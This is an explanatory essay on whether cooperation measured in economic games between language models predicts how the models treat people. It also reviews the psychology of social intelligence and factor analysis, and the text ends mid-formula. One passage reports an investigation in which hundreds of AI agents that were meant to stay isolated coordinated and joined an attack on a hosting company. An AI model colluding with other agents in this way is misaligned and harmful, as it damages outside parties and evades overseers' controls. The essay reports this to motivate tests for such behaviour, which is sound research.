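# Is there a general cooperative disposition in language models across partners?

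## The question and the background it needs

A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency, across many situations, to accept losses or forgo gains for the benefit of a partner or group. Researchers now ascribe such dispositions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, based on how the models play short economic games. Dispositions in this sense are propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes propensities, which are what a system tends to do, from capabilities, which are what it can do. A model may work out how both sides could gain and still take the selfish option.

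In most of these games, the other player is also an AI system, but many of these models will deal mainly with people, as negotiators, advisers and assistants. The question is whether a model's behavior with AI partners is evidence of how it will treat people.

Much of the imbalance arises because experiments with people take more money and effort than experiments between models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models in 38 games. The models played one another or simple programmed strategies such as "always defect". In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied how people play one game with one model, GPT-5.2. They recruited 234 participants, 180 of whom faced the model, and used two university laboratories between March and June 2026. They exhausted the pool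 of volunteers at the first laboratory and paid participants £14.89 each on average. Testing each of Affonso's 25 models in all 38 games this way would take 950 such experiments.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, recommend games as a quick screen before deployment, at a median of 67 times the speed of the full task. That task was report-writing by teams of AI agents, so they checked the games only against behaviour among AI systems. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software together, makes the link to human partners explicit, theorizing that cooperation between agents and cooperation between agents and humans "rely on the same coordination abilities". This conjecture is about the ability to cooperate, not the propensity to do so.

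Studies that compare models with people don't always test how a model behaves with a human partner. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen of these comparisons, and several only set a model's score beside a published human average. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and humans 37 percent, but none of those humans played with the model.

### Five games

Most of the evidence comes from five games. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for psychologists, describes all five and the motives that each one mixes together. The human averages below come from that review.

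In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Affonso used:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for partner |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for partner | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. About 47 percent of people cooperate, though the rate ranges from 5 to 97 percent across studies. A cooperative choice shows some concern for the partner, but it also depends on what the player expects the partner to do. Someone who would gladly cooperate with a cooperator may defect because they expect the partner to defect.

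Repeating the game gives players a selfish reason to cooperate, since cooperating now can lead their partner to cooperate later. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 percent when partners changed. The model Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Average cooperation rates can also hide large changes between rounds. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and in none of the last, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds.

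The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each and may put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Player *i*, who contributes *g*ᵢ, ends with

10 − *g*ᵢ + (2/4) × (sum of all contributions).

In this four-player public goods game, each token a player puts in the pot returns only half a token to that player, so a selfish player gives nothing. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 tokens, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. A lone free-rider among three full contributors gets 25 and leaves them with 15 each. People contribute roughly 40 percent on average. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player public goods game with only two options and involves the same motives, so if a player behaves similarly in any two games, it should be in these.

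In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum such as 10 tokens and decides how many to give to a recipient who has no say. People give about 30 percent on average, and around a third give nothing. Because the dictator doesn't need to predict anyone's reaction, giving is the cleanest of the five measures of unconditional concern for others. However, the game can't distinguish a wish to help from attachment to a norm of equal shares.

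In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers the responder some of the 10 tokens. If the responder accepts, the split stands, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offer about 40 percent. Responders hardly ever refuse offers that large and almost always refuse offers below 10 percent. An offer of 4 tokens may therefore come from generosity or from fear of rejection. Thielmann and colleagues suggest having the same person play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. A player who keeps everything as dictator but offers 4 tokens as proposer probably did not make that offer out of generosity. A refusal is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a sense of fairness or from spite.

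In the trust game, an investor sends part of an endowment to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. Investors typically send half, and trustees return about 37 percent of what they receive. An investor with 10 tokens therefore sends 5, the trustee receives 15 and returns about 5.5, and the investor finishes with 10.5, slightly more than the 10 they would have had by sending nothing. The amount sent reflects goodwill, willingness to take risks, and a belief about the trustee's honesty. Returning tokens is closer to giving in the dictator game, though it is also partly repayment of a favour.

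The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because a system that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is easy to exploit, and few people would want to deploy it.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays a game through text. Affonso's prompt contains the rules (including the payoffs and the number of rounds), the history of moves so far, and a request for the next choice. The options are labeled with neutral letters such as J and F, in random order, to keep the word "cooperate" and the order of the options from swaying the answer. A program reads the reply, calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the updated prompt.

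People in laboratory games play for money, so, as Thielmann and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to look generous has to give some of it up. The model plays for points it can't spend, so in that respect its choices are closer to questionnaire answers than a person's are.

The prompt also determines what information the model has about its partner. Affonso's prompt mentions only "another player". The prompt in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes the model's neighbours in a network as humans. This is a label condition, in which the prompt identifies the partner as human or AI, whether or not such a partner exists.

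### From scores to a disposition

Nobody can observe a disposition directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and they usually study it by taking several imperfect measures and checking whether they correlate. Kearns (2026) uses both the term and the method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In an invented example, four models cooperate in 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and contribute 20, 30, 60 and 50 percent, respectively, in public goods games. The correlation is 0.85 because models that score higher on one measure mostly score higher on the other, though the top two swap places. Subtracting 20 points from every contribution would leave the correlation at 0.85, because it depends on how the models differ from one another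 and not on their average level.

With many games there are many correlations, and a factor is a way to condense them. In its simplest form the model for each game is

score = loading × factor + remainder,

where the factor is a single number for each player, the loading says how strongly this game depends on it, and the remainder holds whatever is peculiar to the game plus chance. High loadings everywhere would fit a general cooperative disposition. They would not prove one, because a factor records that scores move together and is silent on why. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of ability tests appeared to be a stand-in for the size of the models.

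Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that would recur in a repeat measurement. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the true cooperation rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a variance of 400. If we score each model on ten independent decisions, chance adds a variance of about 250 for a model whose true rate is near 50 percent. Reliability is then 400/(400 + 250), or 0.62. With a hundred decisions, the chance variance falls to 25 and reliability rises to 0.94. Noise also lowers correlations, so two scores with reliability 0.62 would correlate at only about 0.62 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

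### The inference in four premises

Psychologists ask of any test whether it has construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. On the modern view set out in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), validity does not belong to a test as such. It belongs to an argument for reading the scores in a particular way. A prisoner's dilemma score could be good evidence about AI teammates and poor evidence about human customers. The second reading needs four premises:

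1. The model's score with AI partners is reliable.
2. The score reflects a disposition and not the format of the test.
3. The same disposition governs behaviour toward partners that the model takes to be human.
4. Dealing with real people brings in nothing that overturns it.

Together, these premises imply that the score predicts how the model will treat people. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true. If one is false, the score gives us no reason to think the model treats people well, though this wouldn't show that it treats them badly.

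The first is the easiest to get, since another run takes little effort, but researchers do not always get it. Affonso's nine frontier models, the most capable in the sample, played each game against each programmed strategy once. That is enough to distinguish a model near 70 percent from one near zero, but it is weak evidence for ranking four Anthropic models that all lie between 69.0 and 71.5 percent.

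A perfectly reliable score can still fail the second premise. A model that always picked the first option on the list would get the same score every time, but the score would result from the order of the options. Psychologists call score differences that come from the way a test is given method variance. Wording can matter as much as layout. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game and changed a single word describing its character. It gave away 49.1 percent as a generous decision-maker and 22.1 percent as a selfish one. A giving rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, though the change is not a defect, since an obedient model should respond to such a word. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*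 (2025) reports a similar problem from a contest to build cooperative agents, in which several entrants said their agents had scored markedly higher on the practice scenarios than on the ones used for judging.

The third premise concerns what the model believes about its partner, or at least what its prompt tells it. A model might show one steady disposition toward other programs and a different one toward people. Developers train chatbots to help their users, who are mostly human, so models may well cooperate more with people, but this is a guess and doesn't indicate how large the difference would be. The premise is easy to test because researchers can change whether the prompt labels the partner a person or a program, without recruiting human participants.

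The fourth does require them. Real people talk, bear grudges, and adjust to what they think their partner is. When Anwar and Georgalos let participants chat before every round, the most common strategy against another human was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, at an estimated 40 percent. Against the AI, tit-for-tat disappeared and unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy, also at 40 percent. Chat had an even larger effect, raising cooperation with the model from 49 percent of rounds without it to 84 percent after a single exchange of messages.

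Such differences will affect the score of a model that reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after the other players in Affonso's study had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after they had defected. With people who cooperate in 49 percent of rounds, its own rate should be about 0.49 × 92.8 + 0.51 × 4.5, or 48 percent. With people who cooperate in 84 percent, it should be about 79 percent. These estimates are rough because the people's rates come from an experiment with another model and the calculation ignores how each side's moves affect the other's. Still, the same disposition produces scores 31 points apart. GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 2.1 percent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 percent after defection, would stay below 3 percent with either group. A change of partner might therefore alter the models' scores without changing which model scores higher.

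## What it means for a model to have a cooperative disposition

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 rested on how it responds to a partner's last move. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, meaning a property that concerns what would happen under given conditions. Their usual example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, even if it never is.

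Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are dispositions too. They write a disposition as

p(*v* | *π*, *θ*),

the probability of some behaviour *v*, given measurable features of the situation *π* and fixed properties of the system *θ*. To measure it, a researcher holds the system constant, varies one feature of the situation and records how the probability changes. The result is a curve. If the feature makes the task harder, such as the number of steps in a sum, the curve describes a capability. If it changes the incentives, the curve describes a propensity.

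For cooperation, the relevant incentives include what the model gives up by helping, how much the partner gains, how the partner has behaved and who the partner is. The kind of partner is therefore one of the features in *π*, and the question is how far the curve moves when a person replaces a program. A shift toward more cooperation is not necessarily an improvement. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), more of a capability consistently improves performance, while too much or too little of a propensity can hurt it.

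A single average can't replace the curve. Voudouris and colleagues imagine somebody who has no theory of heat and wants to know the temperature of a cup of tea. This person dips in glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands, and notes whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each hand flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the person records the temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would score higher, but the score also depends on which objects the person used. A cooperation rate averaged over many games likewise depends on which games are included. If we add ten games in which a model gives up almost nothing by cooperating, every model's rate will probably go up, even though the models haven't changed.

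The same argument counts against relying on factors alone. Voudouris and colleagues object to statistical models that infer a hidden trait only from patterns of success and failure, because the estimate for one system then depends on which others are in the sample. A disposition shouldn't depend on that, just as a glass's fragility doesn't depend on which other glasses it is compared with. To find out what a factor represents, researchers need to run experiments that vary the incentives.

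*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes one such experiment. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, that agent must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn 0.35 points from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid the fee 98.9 percent of the time when it was 0.15 and 4.4 percent of the time when it was 0.40. The average of these rates, about 52 percent, would not describe the model's behavior at either fee.

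### Other reasons for a cooperative choice

A model can cooperate without having a cooperative disposition. For example, it may be reciprocating, building a reputation, obeying the prompt, misunderstanding the game, or recalling the game from a textbook.

Reciprocity is the hardest to separate from cooperativeness because it is partly a form of it. A model that returns a favour when it has nothing more to gain gives something up, but in a repeated game a selfish player returns favours too. Researchers can test for reciprocity by changing how the partner behaves. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) had five small models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners, some generous and some designed to exploit cooperation. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous partners, while for Olmo-3-7B the difference was only 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B was 28 points more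 likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated, which may reflect a failure to follow the game more than kindness.

Economists can measure how much of a person's cooperation is reciprocity. In *The determinants of trust*, participants in a public goods game stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 10. The slope of their answers measures reciprocity. Someone who gives 2 tokens when the others give nothing, and half a token more for each token the others give on average, has a slope of 0.5, but reciprocity can't explain the first 2 tokens.

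A model may also cooperate to build a good reputation. Jung and colleagues tested this in single rounds where the prompt described the model's choice either as anonymous or as visible to future opponents. Visibility raised cooperation by 11.6 points among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 3.9 points among ordinary chat models. When choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best reputation than against those with the next-best.

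Models can cooperate much more when they expect to meet the same partner again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. The models achieved 7 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation in single rounds and 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly. The reasons the models wrote down were mostly about their own points. A model can therefore score high in repeated games without any concern for its partner, which makes single rounds and known last rounds especially informative.

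In the single rounds of *CoopEval*, the prompt instructed every model to maximise its own points, so defection may show only that the models followed the prompt. Models can likewise cooperate out of obedience if the prompt talks about teamwork. Researchers can test for this by removing the instruction, then reversing it, and checking which choices stay the same.

In a second experiment, Malenfant gave models a private payoff to pursue and a programmed partner whose success depended on their help. For example, if the fee for helping is 0.10 points and the model receives 40 percent of a 1-point team reward, helping earns it 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 points. Its own work earns 0.35, so helping lowers its payoff by 0.05 while the partner gains 0.60. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent. Obedience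 to the stated objective can't explain this help. However, the help consisted of a safety warning, and the models' written reasons sometimes stressed preventing an unsafe choice, so they may have been following their safety training more than caring for a partner.

The details also show that a single rate of helping can hide large differences between situations. Opus 4.8 helped in only 14.8 percent of the decisions where the loss was smallest, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. Fable 5 nearly always helped the programmed partner, but it helped only 5.6 percent of the time when both agents were live models and the fee was 0.15. This may be because the programmed partner was certain to make good use of the help, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

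Cooperation can also be a mistake. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts to a public good even when contributions returned nothing and so helped nobody. Making the cooperative option useless is a good test, because a player who wants to help should stop contributing. The equivalent test for people replaces the other players with computers. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers, and most said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

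Comprehension questions don't always reveal whether players understand a game. One research team reported that at most 4 percent of its participants misunderstood the public goods game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74 percent of participants in one of that team's experiments got a different comprehension question wrong after passing a quiz on the rules. Recent models do well on such questions. The five in Malenfant's second experiment identified the better-paying option at least 99.7 percent of the time. But models don't always act on what they understand. Tewolde and colleagues saw the older GPT-4o recognise that one option paid more whatever the others did, then choose at random to "stay unpredictable".

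Researchers use computer partners to control for confusion because no person gains when somebody gives to a computer. Much the same is true when a model gives points to another model. The model could be following a habit or rule that extends to people, but it could equally be indifferent to points that mean nothing to anyone.

Finally, a model may seem to have a cooperative disposition when it is recalling what it learned about a game in training. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) re-examined an experiment in which groups of models seemed to develop shared conventions spontaneously. They showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew the best move, so the original results could have come from memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, memory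 could make a model either more or less cooperative, since textbooks teach both that defection is the rational move in a single round and that tit-for-tat did well in a famous tournament.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options is enough, and recommend inventing a new game. An easier test is to keep the payoffs and change the description. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, did this for seven economic tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. They fitted a simple statistical rule that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions, then applied it to a new description. The rule often predicted choices less accurately than one fitted directly to the new description. The tested models were mostly small and are now old, and the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did better.

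If a model's cooperation changes when a game is disguised, that doesn't prove the model was relying on recall, because the new story may itself affect the model. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 always cooperated when the game involved friends sharing something, whatever the payoffs were. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the scale of all the payoffs changes how much models cooperate, even though the game is the same in theory. A model can also play a disguised game well without recognizing it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), a Gemini model played a disguised tic-tac-toe almost perfectly but identified the game in only a quarter of its reasoning traces. A researcher should attribute cooperation to recall only if the model names the game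 and its cooperation changes in an unfamiliar game with the same incentives.

### Three senses of "general"

Even if a model passes all these tests with AI partners, whether its disposition is general across partners depends on what "general" means. The table below uses invented numbers to show four models' cooperation rates, in percent, with AI partners, followed by two possible sets of results with people.

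| Model | With AI partners | With people, result 1 | With people, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 85 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 95 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Correlation with the AI column | | 0.98 | −0.71 |

In result 1, all the models cooperate more with people than with AI partners, but they keep their order. This is rank-order consistency without mean-level consistency, which requires the same average amount of cooperation with both kinds of partner. In result 2, the average is 50 percent with either kind of partner, so a study that reported only averages would find no difference. Yet the models that cooperate most with AI partners are among the least cooperative with people. The average can stay the same while the order changes because some models cooperate more with people and others cooperate less. If each model kept the same rate with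 both kinds of partner, the order would stay the same too.

Which sense matters depends on the decision. A company choosing the more cooperative of two models to serve customers needs their ranking to stay the same across partners. A regulator who wants at least 80 percent cooperation with people needs to know the level of cooperation, which even a perfect correlation across partners wouldn't provide.

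The third sense is that the scores have the same structure, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma loads 0.8 on a cooperation factor with AI partners but only 0.1 with people, perhaps because developers have trained all the models to be agreeable to users and the remaining differences are mostly chance. A cooperation rate of 60 percent then reflects different things in the two columns, and it isn't clear what comparing either levels or ranks would show. Checking for invariance takes several games with each kind of partner, whereas the table needs only one.

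A propensity may help explain a model's behavior in some situations and be completely irrelevant in others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) found that a measure of ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about, helped explain results on tests where half the questions had no answer in the text provided. A cooperative disposition that appears in games between programs might likewise have little to do with how a model answers a customer.

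### Who is the individual?

The table has one row per model, but it isn't obvious whether a row should describe the model alone or the finished product that contains it. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model inside such a product to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and box together may be sturdy, so a tester has to decide which to measure.

It makes more sense to attribute a cooperative disposition to a single model version than to a brand, because a version's training is fixed. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, so neither "GPT" nor "Gemini" has a stable disposition to generalise from. For a single version, the question is whether training has left a tendency to cooperate that persists across prompts and partners.

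People usually use a model product with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for the model. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, adding one sentence reminding Qwen3-8B that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total widened the gap between its treatment of generous and exploitative partners from 53 to 80 points. Malenfant used a program to improve the prompt for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, and costly help fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent, because the model had learned to guess the unsafe option from a pattern. Team success alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how cooperative the model had become.

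Some researchers treat each persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to play, as a separate participant. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) shows that a persona can change how much the model's cooperation depends on its partner's behavior, as well as how much it cooperates overall. In the control condition, GPT-3.5's odds of cooperating with a partner that always defected were 0.28 times its odds with one that always cooperated. When it played a competitive character, there was no clear difference between the two.

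Personas are convenient because a researcher can write thousands of them, but comparing personas measures differences between characters rather than between models. For example, suppose ten models each play a generous and a selfish character. Every model gives 45 percent in the dictator game and cooperates in 90 percent of prisoner's dilemmas as the generous character, but gives 5 percent and cooperates in 10 percent as the selfish one. Across the twenty characters, the two games correlate perfectly, so there seems to be a strong general disposition. But the ten models behave identically, so there are no differences between them to correlate. The perfect correlation arises because the models all interpret "generous" and "selfish" the same way, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

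For decisions about deployment, it makes sense to test the model version for a cooperative disposition under the system prompt it will actually have. To learn what training does, it makes more sense to average the version's behavior over many system prompts.

### Tilli's alternative to games

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that games are a poor basis for evaluating cooperativeness. Simple games don't resemble the situations we care about, and in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models are sensitive to irrelevant framing and have probably seen the classic games in training. They may also notice that they are being tested. If they aren't yet good at pursuing goals, their cooperation could come from incompetence and give false reassurance.

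The worry about incompetence is now much weaker, at least for simple games. Malenfant's models understood their payoffs almost perfectly, and those in *CoopEval* cooperated far more once cooperation served their interests. The worry about framing looks stronger, given the results of Dong and colleagues and of the payoff-scaling experiments.

Tilli would rather break cooperation down into the properties that produce it. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents and, separately, how much of it a given agent has. These properties include altruism, spite, trustworthiness, the ability to judge others' trustworthiness, and how easily others can exploit the agent. Tilli does not claim that all of them are desirable.

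One item is impartiality, meaning whether an agent cooperates better with some counterparties than others "when distinctions are irrelevant to cooperation". This makes equal treatment of different kinds of partner a separate property, so a model could be very altruistic and also very partial. But a model that favours people over programs may be responding to a relevant difference, because a person can lose savings or get hurt, and it is far from clear that a program can lose anything. Anyone testing for impartiality has to decide whether that difference is relevant before counting unequal treatment as a fault.

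Property tests probably can't avoid games entirely either. Testing whether a model is altruistic requires giving it a chance to help someone by sacrificing something of its own, which is a dictator game with a different story. Properties may also combine in unexpected ways; for example, an altruistic agent that is a poor judge of character could end up funding exploiters.

Tilli would still use simulated dilemmas to check predictions, which seems right. A researcher would measure a model's reciprocity and altruism separately, predict from those measurements that it should cooperate with a given partner in, say, 80 percent of rounds, and then run the game. If the model cooperated in only 30 percent, that would show that the list of properties had missed something. This tests an explanation of the model's behavior, a much more modest aim than certifying the model as cooperative.

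### Cooperation at people's expense

A model can also fail to be impartial by favouring other AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

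Accepting a risk for a group's benefit fits the definition of a cooperative disposition, but the definition doesn't cover how a model treats anyone outside the group. The standard games don't test this either. A prisoner's dilemma between two AI systems has no bystanders, so a model that cares about others in general could get the same score as one that is loyal only to fellow agents.

It would be easy to add a bystander to the four-player public goods game, in which each token contributed costs the giver 1 token and returns 2 to the group. Suppose each contribution also takes 2 tokens from a person who isn't playing. The group still gains, but the players and the bystander together lose 1 token for each one contributed. A model with a general concern for others should contribute less than it did before. If it contributes just as much, its high score with AI partners is no reason to expect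 it to treat people well, and may be a reason to worry that it won't.

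## How psychologists tested whether social intelligence is one ability or many

Long before researchers tested language models with games, psychologists asked whether people who are good at dealing with others in one way are also good at it in other ways. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence by whether a person reasons about ideas, objects or people. He defined the social kind as the ability to understand and manage other people and to behave wisely toward them. Weis and Süß (2005) point out in their review, *Social Intelligence*, that this definition combines understanding people with acting well toward them, and that nearly all later definitions keep only one of the two.

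David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known intelligence tests, thought the concept of social intelligence was unnecessary. *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* (Meyer, Sommer and Hildebrandt, 2021) quotes his view that it is "just general intelligence applied to social situations".

If Thorndike was right, tests of social intelligence should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with academic tests (discriminant validity). If Wechsler was right, social tests should correlate with academic tests about as strongly as with one another. Both men could also be wrong, and social tests might measure a collection of skills that have little to do with each other or with anything else.

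### Tests in words, pictures and interviews

The first broad test, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, dates from the 1920s. It asked people to solve social problems, remember names and faces, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour, name the emotion behind a statement and choose the best ending for a joke. According to Weis and Süß, scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence and showed no convergent validity with other social measures. The test may therefore have mostly measured how well people read.

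By 1960, several leading psychologists, including Wechsler and Thorndike's son Robert, had dismissed the concept of social intelligence. A historical sketch in the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story* describes most of the research up to that time as a "largely mindless" search for anything that correlated with one bad test.

J. P. Guilford tried to measure social intelligence without relying on words. His theory of intelligence crossed five mental operations with four kinds of content and six kinds of product to give 120 separate abilities, and he treated the 30 that concerned behaviour as social intelligence. He and Maureen O'Sullivan wrote tests that consisted mostly of photographs and cartoons. In one, people picked the face that expressed the same thing as three others. O'Sullivan and Guilford found no substantial correlations between scores on these tests and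 general intellectual ability. But when Riggio and colleagues gave people four of the tests in 1991, the scores fell on the same factor as a vocabulary test.

Daniel Keating's 1978 study is the best-known failure to find a separate social ability. Keating gave 117 people three social tests and three academic ones. One of the social tests, the Chapin Social Insight Test, describes a social problem and asks for the most intelligent explanation or solution. The social tests correlated no more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, and no social factor emerged. The social tests were also no better than the academic tests at predicting how well people functioned socially. These results fit Wechsler's view, but they are weak evidence about other forms of social intelligence because all three social tests were written.

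Martin Ford and Marie Tisak got a different result in 1983 with different measures. They interviewed more than 600 high-school students and rated how effectively each one spoke, how well they responded to questions and whether their body language was appropriate. They also collected reports of social skill from the students and from others. These social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with academic ability and formed a separate factor.

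Ford and Tisak had also changed the definition to "one's ability to accomplish relevant objectives in specific social settings", as quoted in Mauthe's *An Investigation of the Content and Context of Social Intelligence* (1989). A student can do that without being able to explain it on paper. The separate factor might also have arisen because the social measures were people's ratings, whereas the academic ones came from tests and schoolwork. To rule this out, researchers use multitrait-multimethod designs, which measure each ability in several formats.

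In 1984 Frederiksen and colleagues asked participants to play a doctor interviewing a patient. Some correlations between interview performance and academic ability were negative. That would be strange if interview performance reflected a kind of intelligence, because tests of mental ability nearly always correlate positively.

Weis and Süß later tested 118 high-school and first-year psychology students in *Reviving the search for social intelligence* (2007). They measured social understanding, social memory and social knowledge using written, pictorial and video tests, and the results supported three distinct factors. Correlations with academic intelligence were generally low, except for the social memory tests. Remembering facts about people seems to rely largely on general memory, though the social memory tests still had something in common that academic scores did not explain.

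### How factor analysis works

All of these studies looked for factors, so it helps to see what a factor requires of the data. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests: recognising emotions in faces, judging social situations, vocabulary and number series. We rescale each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In symbols, the one-factor formula for a score on test *i* is

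*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*F* + *e*ᵢ,

where *F* is the factor, also rescaled, λᵢ the loading and *e*ᵢ the remainder. The remainders have nothing to do with *F* or with each other.

For scores on this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average of their product across people. Multiplying the first two tests gives

*x*₁*x*₂ = λ₁λ₂*F*² + λ₁*Fe*₂ + λ₂*Fe*₁ + *e*₁*e*₂.

The average of *F*² is 1 and the other three terms average to 0, so the correlation is λ₁λ₂. **If there is only one factor, every correlation is the product of two loadings.** This is a strong requirement that real data can violate. The table gives invented correlations for two groups of people.

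| Pair of tests | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and situations | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Faces and vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Faces and numbers | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Situations and vocabulary | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Situations and numbers | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Vocabulary and numbers | 0.30 | 0.60 |

To find the loading of the faces test in Group 1, we multiply its correlations with situations and vocabulary, then divide by the correlation between those two tests. The other loadings cancel, leaving the square of the faces loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The situations test must then load 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, vocabulary 0.6 and numbers 0.5. This uses four of the six correlations, so we can check the loadings against the other two. The loadings imply correlations of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 between situations and numbers and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between vocabulary and numbers, which match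 the Group 1 values.

The same steps in Group 2 give loadings of 0.77 each for faces and situations, and 0.39 each for vocabulary and numbers. Situations and numbers should then correlate at 0.30, which matches the actual correlation. But vocabulary and numbers should correlate at 0.15, and they actually correlate at 0.60. No other set of loadings reproduces all six correlations either.

Yet every correlation in both groups is positive, and the averages are almost the same, 0.42 and 0.40. A researcher who reported only the average would miss the difference between the groups. In real samples, chance also shifts each correlation a little, so software finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations together and tests whether the remaining gaps are larger than chance would produce.

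### Four models of the same scores

When a single factor doesn't fit the data, researchers have three common alternatives. The simplest for Group 2 is a correlated-factor model, in which a social factor explains the first two tests and an academic factor explains the other two. Each test loads 0.77 on its own factor, and the factors correlate at 0.50. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.60 between the two social tests, and 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.77 ≈ 0.30 between a social test and an academic one.

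A higher-order model explains why the two factors correlate by placing a general factor above them. If each loads 0.71 on it, their correlation is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50. In a bifactor model, the general factor sits beside the narrower ones, and each test depends directly on both:

*x* = *aG* + *bS* + *e*.

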